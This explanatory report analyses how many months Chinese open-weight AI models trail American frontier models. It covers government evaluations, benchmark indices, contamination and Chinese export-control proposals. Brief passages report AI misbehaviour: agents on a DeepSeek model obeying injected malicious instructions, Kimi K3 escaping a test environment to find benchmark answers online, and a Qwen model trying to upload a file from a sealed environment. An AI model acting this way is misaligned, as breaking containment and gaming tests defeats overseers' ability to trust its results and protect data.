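The choice of tests matters much more here than random error in the scores. DeepSeek's selection and CAISI's give results about six months apart. If GPT-5 also had about 800 points, American models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or about 33 a month. At that rate, V4-Pro's margin of error of ±28 points is equivalent to less than one month of progress.

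### How far to trust CAISI's result

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4-Pro did well. This is an advantage over a developer's own table, but an evaluator can still choose, before any results are in, the kinds of test that suit one country's models.

CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly. This is good evidence that the weights and settings were right, but GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions. In PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. GPQA-Diamond would not have revealed a fault in how V4-Pro worked with CAISI's agent software.

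CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and the same token limit. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but some models may do better with software designed for them, and a user could let a cheap model use more tokens for the same money. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of the 285 CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and estimated the 32% from those results, with the statistical method it also used for the overall score.

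PortBench's secrecy is a harder problem, because outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair or its scoring is sound. As of May, CAISI had published only a short description of it. But publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, as the K2 Think dispute showed. The result doesn't depend on PortBench alone, though. V4-Pro was about as far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond and on ARC-AGI-2, which is run by a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation.

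CAISI's private test questions may also be less well hidden from American developers. CAISI ran V4-Pro on servers under its own control, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the testers reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. There is no evidence that either company has trained on the questions, but CAISI has to trust the operators of those services with them, which it doesn't have to do with DeepSeek.

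CAISI is not a neutral party either. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and one of its jobs is to help maintain American leadership in AI. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's testers have been more even-handed. They reported that V4-Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most tests. They also tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, without which its scores would have been 5–10% lower.

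The weakest part of the May evaluation is the comparison with GPT-5, because GPT-5 is not in the results table. CAISI had published some of GPT-5's scores in its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and four of those benchmarks are also in V4-Pro's table:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% |
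| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 96% |

V4-Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all four tests. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, which would make the scores less comparable. If it did not, V4-Pro must have scored lower than GPT-5 on other tests, most likely the three hard ones, for the two models to come out level overall. Someone who doubted those three tests would have good reason to think the eight-month estimate was too long.

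Other measures show a smaller gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year. But a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the tests are, so a small one is compatible with a lag of many months. In CAISI's results, V4-Pro's average score was 2% below GPT-5.5's in mathematics and 55% below it in hacking.

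### What V4-Pro cost to use

CAISI compared V4-Pro's cost only with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model left after it excluded those that did much worse on public benchmarks or charged much more per token. For tasks that both models solved, CAISI multiplied the tokens each model used by its developer's prices. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

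This was a fair choice for a customer who wants the cheapest model about as capable as V4-Pro, since the two models' overall scores were close. The comparison left out ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench for technical reasons. It also left out the expensive models that DeepSeek presented as V4-Pro's equals, and V4-Pro would have looked far cheaper next to those.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a different reference model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and found that V4-Pro performed about as well on its short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Opus 4.5 therefore cost about 45 times as much, although AISI used advertised prices and the real costs may vary.

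DeepSeek had improved even by CAISI's measure. In September 2025, CAISI had found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

### Earlier evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap varied by subject much as V4-Pro's did seven months later. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89% and the best American model scored 90%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 74%. NIST put the gap in software engineering and hacking at more than 20%, but did not estimate the lag in months.

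Much of that evaluation was about security rather than capability. For example, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. A company deciding whether to use the model needs to know this, but it doesn't show how far DeepSeek trails in capability.

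Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits the results on Cybench, a hacking test where both models scored 40%. It seems to understate the gain on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, where Kimi scored 51% and V3.1 37%. Kimi also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

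CAISI didn't estimate Kimi's lag either, but its table gives a rough minimum for some skills. Kimi scored below Anthropic's Opus 4 on both hacking tests and on SWE-Bench Verified. Opus 4 was more than five months old by then, so Kimi was at least that far behind in those skills. Kimi was a stronger model than R1 but had about a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face in its first month.

### Has the lag held?

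Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, less than eight weeks after V4-Pro. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That gives a lag of about six months overall and about four months in hacking. CAISI (2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

At first sight, China had gained two months on the United States since V4-Pro. The detailed scores make this doubtful:

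| Benchmark | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| FrontierScience | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 39.3% |

The difference was clearly larger than the margins of error only on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The two models scored within about two points of each other on all three mathematics tests.

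CAISI had meanwhile changed its tests. Its July results don't include ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks that had lowered V4-Pro's score, or any other test of abstract reasoning. They include a new hacking test, ExploitBench. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the change of tests. CAISI would have to compare V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on the same tests to find out how much.

Z.ai, like DeepSeek, rated its model higher than CAISI did. It claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a secret test. This time there was also a gap on a public test, SWE-Bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%.

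Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published preliminary results that covered only hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They calculated K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone, so the score had a wider margin of error than other models' scores. They did not give an estimate of K3's lag in months.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack, while the best models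 did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also tried K3 in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is more worrying than its average result because an attacker can keep trying. However, the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

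K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but the lag may not have shrunk, because the American models were improving too. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench. K3 came out 12 weeks after GPT-5.5 and scored lower, so it was probably at least 12 weeks behind on this test. The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in its own assessment and 24% in the results that include K3.

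CAISI's published estimate of the lag fell from about eight months for V4-Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, but the two estimates are based on different tests. CAISI has given no overall figure for K3. By late November the government had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its NIST page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2. The unit's latest estimate for overall capability therefore appears to be six months, which predates K3 and the Chinese models released that autumn.

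## Estimates of how many months open models trail

CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Other analysts' 2026 estimates based on benchmark results ranged from just over one month to ten months. Most compared open-weight models with closed ones, which by then was almost the same as comparing China with the United States.

In one analysis, the best open models trailed the best closed models by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones.

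### Measuring the gap at fixed scores

The researchers divided each benchmark's scale into thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold they found the first closed model and the first open model to reach it, and counted the months in between. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, 130 days later:

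130 / 30.4 ≈ 4.3 months

Each crossing is one data point, and the analysis has about 110. If the same two models were first at several thresholds of one benchmark, the researchers counted the pair once. They dropped a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it earlier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the researchers overruled it in some cases, always to accept a data point it had rejected.

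The 4.3-month gap could be dated to September 2024, when the closed model was released, or to January 2025, when the open model was. The researchers date every gap by the open model's release, because open models have not yet reached some of the thresholds closed models have crossed. Suppose open models take three months to reach half of the thresholds and nine months to reach the other half. Of the thresholds closed models crossed five months ago, open models have reached only the three-month half. Dating gaps by the closed model would therefore give a recent average of three months, when the true average is six. Dating by the open model avoids this bias, since new open models close both short and long gaps.

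The threshold method tends to give a longer lag than a comparison of top scores. Suppose closed models reach 25% on a test in January, 40% in May and 50% in September, and an open model jumps from below 25% to 50% in December. The threshold method records gaps of 11, 7 and 3 months, which average 7. Comparing only top scores puts the open model 3 months behind. Both figures are right, but the 7-month average measures how long people waited for an open model at each level, while the 3-month gap measures how long ago closed models first reached the new model's level.

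### Contamination and training towards a test

Open models may do better on public benchmarks because they have seen the questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence of this in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using MATH-500, the older benchmark that K2 Think's base model also seemed to remember. Given only the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problem word for word on a version of LiveMathBench published after the Qwen model.

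Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model further while rewarding its answers at random. Its MATH-500 score still rose, though part of the gain came from adapting to the format. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had mostly helped the model recall answers it had already memorised.

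These results come from a small Qwen2.5 model, so they don't show that the leading Chinese models of 2026 were contaminated. They also don't show that Alibaba cheated, because a developer that trains on most of the public web will pick up some benchmark problems and their solutions by accident.

Contamination affects closed models too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing that benchmark. OpenAI found that, on some tasks, every frontier model it tested could reproduce either the original programmer's bug fix or details of the problem word for word. Contamination makes the lag look shorter only if it raises open models' scores more than closed models'.

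Faulty questions can also hide a lag. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark, concentrating on problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. As a share of the whole benchmark, that is at least

0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 16%

When scores on a test approach the maximum, a better model can score only slightly higher than a weaker one, so an open model can appear to have caught up with a closed model that is still more capable.

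Developers can also raise a score without leaked questions by training a model on many tasks that resemble the benchmark's. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively than closed ones. But closed models have also improved very fast on public tests. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, frontier models went from solving 23.3% of the tasks to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this was surely real progress, but the scores alone can't show how much.

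### Hosting faults and other biases

The gap measured on private benchmarks could also be longer than the true gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run the open model through another company that promises not to store data. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Bugs at the hosting company can make the model perform slightly worse, and testers may not notice. Comparing several hosts would catch many of these faults, but it might miss a small loss of quality that affects every host.

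Hosting faults probably don't explain the whole difference, because CAISI ran V4-Pro on its own servers and still found it far behind on PortBench, CAISI's secret software test.

The researchers behind the 17-benchmark analysis, who run one of the private benchmarks themselves, acknowledge several other biases:

- The first model to cross a threshold is often a lucky one. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck.
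- Some private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and testers send some of the ARC-AGI questions through closed developers' services. Both could raise closed models' scores.
- Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves. For only three of the nine public benchmarks did one independent tester run every model under comparable conditions.

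The first two biases make the gap look longer than it is. Subject matter also complicates the comparison, because all three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests are private. Open models may do worse on them because they find reasoning harder, rather than because the questions are secret. Contamination and training towards tests therefore probably explain only part of the four-month difference between the public and private results.

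However, the researchers suspect that developers prepare their models for benchmark-like tasks in general, including those in private tests. They speculate that the gap in everyday work could be even longer than eight to ten months if closed developers learn more from paying customers.

### Four months or six on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like CAISI, it uses item response theory, but it works with a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of the results of individual tasks. The expected score is

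σ(s × (C − D))

where σ is the function in CAISI's formula, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, s, measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Software estimates all three from the published results, so nobody has to decide how much each benchmark should count. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

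Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index, or four months, from January to late May 2026. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, so an open model that is probably weaker can pass. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

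Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6 points, more than GPT-5 (August 2025) but less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), which scored 153.5. By the strict rule, Kimi had not caught up with Gemini, but under the generous rule the two models may count as level because their margins of error overlap widely. Six months is the better estimate of how long open models take to match a closed model's score, while four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

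Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. Its data also had no ECI score for V4-Pro at the time.

### How the choice of tests changes the lag

Lags are much shorter on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which uses weights that the company sets by hand. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a 17 June snapshot of the index to calculate that recent leading open models had trailed by about 2 to 3.5 months at release. V4-Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was then 2.2 months old.

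scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied both indices to Moonshot's Kimi K3. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary calculation of the ECI. One reason is that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was strong at coding. The ECI included FrontierMath, on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

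Artificial Analysis has since launched a second index, the Progress Index, to compare models released years apart. Like the ECI, it uses item response theory. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the index to estimate that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The table compares these lags with CAISI's.

| Open model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
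| V4-Pro | Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| V4-Pro | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |

An October update to the Intelligence Index gives the clearest evidence that the choice of tests matters. In version 4.3, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the best models with released weights 26 points behind. Questions that were private or had withheld answers now made up 60% of the index.

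Four new or revised tests account for nearly all of the 12 points. Multiplying the difference in scores by each test's weight gives its contribution to Opus 5.5's lead:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 46% | 28% or less | 15% | At least 2.7 points |
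| CritPt v2 (research physics) | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 points |

Private questions are at most part of the reason for the wider gap. Artificial Analysis describes only FrontierCode and the CritPt questions as private, and the other two tests contributed more to the gap. The new tests also covered more science and left more room for the best models to pull ahead. In September, Artificial Analysis had already dropped GPQA Diamond, the science test on which V4-Pro had nearly matched Opus 4.6, because models' scores had become too high for the test to be useful.

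### When to start and stop the clock

Even with the same tests, an analyst can get different lags by counting from different days. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, while yaroslavvb measures it only on release days. Suppose each new leading open model is three months behind at release and a better one replaces it after two months. The lag grows from three months to five before each replacement, so Epoch AI's method would give four months and yaroslavvb's would give three, even if both used the same index.

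Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, started the clock with the first important closed model of each of three eras. They chose a different set of tests for each era, scored the models relative to the best result, and averaged the scores:

- In the early era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. An open model, Llama 3.1 405B, passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024.
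- In the reasoning era, R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek's updated R1-0528 closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.
- In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era. This is a weak basis for a forecast because it rests on three cases and on the choice of starting model. They chose Opus 4.5 because they thought it was the first reliable agent. That is a reasonable way to date the era, but it gives a shorter catch-up time than starting from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the same tests and took open models six months to pass.

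The gap seems to move in cycles because a closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, and then others work out how to copy it. An analyst who measures the gap late in a cycle will find a short lag, but that lag is a poor guide to how long open models will need to match the next big advance.

The time since leading models reached an open model's current score can therefore be much shorter than the time open models will need to match today's leading model. K3 was about five months behind on the ECI, but scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, until about March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The projection used an estimated ECI score for Mythos and assumed that Chinese progress would continue at its past rate.

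### Open against closed, and China against the United States

Estimates of the lag used to be longer when they compared countries than when they compared open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 3 months between January 2023 and October 2025.

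The estimated lags for open models and for China differ partly because of Meta, a U.S. company whose Llama models were among the best open models in 2023 and much of 2024. Llama shortened the open models' lag but not China's. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule when comparing countries, treating models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

The two comparisons have given similar results since mid-2024, when Chinese developers began to produce most of the leading open models. In the 17-benchmark analysis, excluding non-Chinese open models made little difference after July 2024. The results will diverge again if Chinese developers stop releasing the weights of their best models.

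China led in open models on the Progress Index on 3 December 2026. Raschka placed the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so Ergo trailed it by about three months.

### How well leaderboards track the frontier

Public leaderboards are a good guide to the direction of progress and the broad order of models, but a poor guide to the distance between them. In late 2026, American closed models led Arena, the Intelligence Index and the Progress Index. Chinese open models were far ahead of where they had been two years earlier on all three.

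The ranking is less reliable when models are close. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their selection of tests, but still prefer Fable for their daily work.

The lag in months is harder to measure because developers release models so often that a small error in a score can span several releases. scaling01 found that the Intelligence Index and the ECI were closely correlated, and used K3's Intelligence Index score to predict its ECI score. The prediction was 158.3 points, but a preliminary calculation from actual benchmark results gave 155.5. That 2.8-point difference moved K3 from level with GPT-5.5, which was 12 weeks old, to closest to GPT-5.3-Codex, which was more than five months old.

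The leaderboards are least useful for judging whether the gap is closing. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb instead found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then shrank. Extending the trends in July 2026 also gave contradictory forecasts, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never catching up on the ECI.

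## Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and weights that are delayed, edited or withheld

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail depend on release dates, which reflect when a company chose to publish a model as well as when it finished building it. In autumn 2026, Moonshot delayed releasing the weights of its best model and deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills, while Alibaba did not release the weights of its best model.

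### Twelve days between launch and weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 in its apps and through its API, the paid connection that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 4 November, and it did. Moonshot had also launched K3 before releasing that model's weights. When DW reported on K3 in July, it expected the weights the following week.

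The delay makes a noticeable difference to the measured lag. Raschka's estimate that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind counts from 4 November. Counting from the launch gives

64 − 12 = 52 days

The longer figure is right for someone who wants to run the model on their own computers, but the shorter one is better evidence of Moonshot's ability because Moonshot was already selling the finished model in October.

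During those 12 days, anyone could send K3.1 Pro test questions through the API, and Artificial Analysis had a score for it before the weights came out. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), written in the same period, was therefore too pessimistic in claiming that nobody outside Moonshot could check the model's scores, though it was right that "open-weight" described only an intention at that point.

A short delay makes commercial sense because once the weights are public, other companies can also sell access to the model, subject to its licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the hub lists a licence specific to the model instead of a standard one such as R1's MIT licence.

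Z.ai seems to have waited longer to release the weights of GLM-5.3. People were already comparing Ox Alpha with GLM-5.3 in August, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) is dated 22 October. An analyst who watched only Hugging Face would have dated the model about two months late.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot did not want the release to extend what freely available models could do. It also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

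| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The results fit Moonshot's stated aim. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, and with them it scored slightly lower.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still kept most of the improvement over K3:

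(81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 83%

Most of the new hacking skill therefore came from training that Moonshot did not class as attack material. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks, including a lot of programming. A model that is better at understanding and repairing software is usually better at breaking it, so a developer would struggle to remove hacking skill without weakening the coding ability that customers pay for.

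An analyst who tested only the released weights would underestimate Moonshot, which had already built something stronger. The analyst could not tell from the weights why the model was weaker at hacking, because a model that never saw attack material can look just like one whose developer tried to teach it hacking and did so less well. Outsiders know about the cuts only because Moonshot disclosed them. This is a particular problem for official evaluators, since the American and British governments' joint assessment of K3 covered only hacking, and the same tests on K3.1 Pro would partly measure Moonshot's caution.

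The released score may also understate what others could do with the model. Someone with the weights could train it on the missing material, although training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would require a great deal of hardware.

Moonshot's numbers deserve some caution, because it wrote the test and outsiders can't run the uncut version. The company also had reasons to want to look capable and responsible. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 was criticized for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

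Alibaba made similar cuts to Qwen4-Max, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). It kept training data about finding and fixing flaws but removed data meant to improve attacks. Developers edit closed models too, so a low hacking score through an API is no better evidence of inability than a low score from downloaded weights.

### What paid access to Qwen4-Max reveals

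Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made it generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that Alibaba had not released the weights but would soon offer smaller versions of the series.

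Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max line with public weights, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba had opened its largest model once and then returned to its usual practice, so this is a smaller break with earlier Qwen flagships than Stan's article suggests.

Anyone who pays can still test Qwen4-Max, and there is good reason to check Alibaba's claims about it. Alibaba said it beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding, but PyTorchKR found it in first place on only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published. On one of the others, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Alibaba's chart gave Kimi K3.1 67.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.6%, while Moonshot had reported 65.7% for its own model and 66.4% for Opus. The two companies disagree about which of these models is better, and an independent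 tester with access to both can find out without the weights.

Prices are a weaker clue. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, Qwen4-Max used 24–35% fewer tokens per task than Qwen3.8-Max. It also uses 71 billion parameters for each token instead of 95 billion. If computation per token is proportional to the parameters used, the computation per task fell to between

0.65 × (71 / 95) ≈ 0.49 and 0.76 × (71 / 95) ≈ 0.57

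of its former level, a drop of 43–51%. The average cost of a task fell by more than that, from $4.43 to $1.67, or 62%. A more efficient attention method might explain the rest, or Alibaba might have accepted a lower profit. It cut the price of cached input (text the model has recently processed) by 70%, which helps customers whose agents reread the same material many times. With the weights, engineers could run the model and measure how much computation it needs. Without them, they can't separate better engineering from a commercial decision to charge less.

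Outsiders also can't verify the parameter counts and new architecture that Alibaba reports. They can't compare the embedding table with those of other models, as Zhang and Goldstein did to trace models' origins. An evaluator with secret questions must send them to Alibaba's servers, whereas CAISI could test V4-Pro on its own. And Alibaba can change or withdraw the model at any time, which it couldn't do to a saved copy of the weights.

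Withholding weights also makes security testing harder. In October Cohere said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but other researchers can check the claim by running the same weights. They can't test Qwen4-Max in a sealed environment, because using it requires sending data to Alibaba.

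### Baidu and the counting of releases

Baidu went from no Hugging Face releases in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025 because its policy changed, rather than because its ability suddenly improved. Hugging Face lists Baidu and MiniMax among the companies that had preferred closed models but turned decisively to open release after R1.

Developers often upload each size and file format of a model separately, so a hundred repositories may contain only a few distinct pieces of research.

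If Baidu returned to its old policy, its release count would fall to zero even if its models kept improving. An analyst who measured output by counting releases would then wrongly report that Baidu's output had collapsed.

It would be harder to notice a company withholding only its best model. TMTPost (钛媒体), in *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, reports that Alibaba plans to release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another. Qwen's release count would then rise, and its downloads probably would too, because small models account for most of them. An analyst tracking only those two numbers would not see that the strongest Qwen4 model was missing.

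In late November, Qwen4-Max was 81 points ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max, Alibaba's open flagship, in web development on Arena, so users would prefer the closed model about 61% of the time. An analyst who judged Alibaba by its best downloadable model would have missed this lead. Comparing a company's best closed model with its best downloadable one is a more sensitive test for a change in release policy than counting repositories.

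### Pressure to publish less

In 2026, Chinese officials considered much tighter limits than they have so far proposed. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce and attended by Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to unnamed sources, participants discussed restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, open and closed, including some not yet released. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had suggested a tiered system for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, while the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or be available only within China.

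On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry formally proposed a milder measure, which would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. They invited comments until 15 November but required exporters to register some transfers immediately, with details of the technology, its recipient and its intended use.

The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Caixin (财新网) reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that the draft would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max exceed that limit, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below it.

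However, the draft exempts technology that is already public. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) told reporters that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, granted more or less on filing. The controls would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported.

These rules would give companies only a slight reason to prefer an API to open weights. Their larger effect may be to create a licensing system that officials could later tighten by refusing licences instead of granting them automatically.

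Developers kept publishing after the draft appeared. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Two weeks later, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was on Hugging Face.

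Moonshot released the larger of the two models, so it is doubtful that the draft forced Alibaba to withhold Qwen4-Max. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the day after the comment period closed, but none of the reports links the two events. A commercial motive is at least as plausible, because Alibaba sells cloud computing and customers can now get its best model only from Alibaba.

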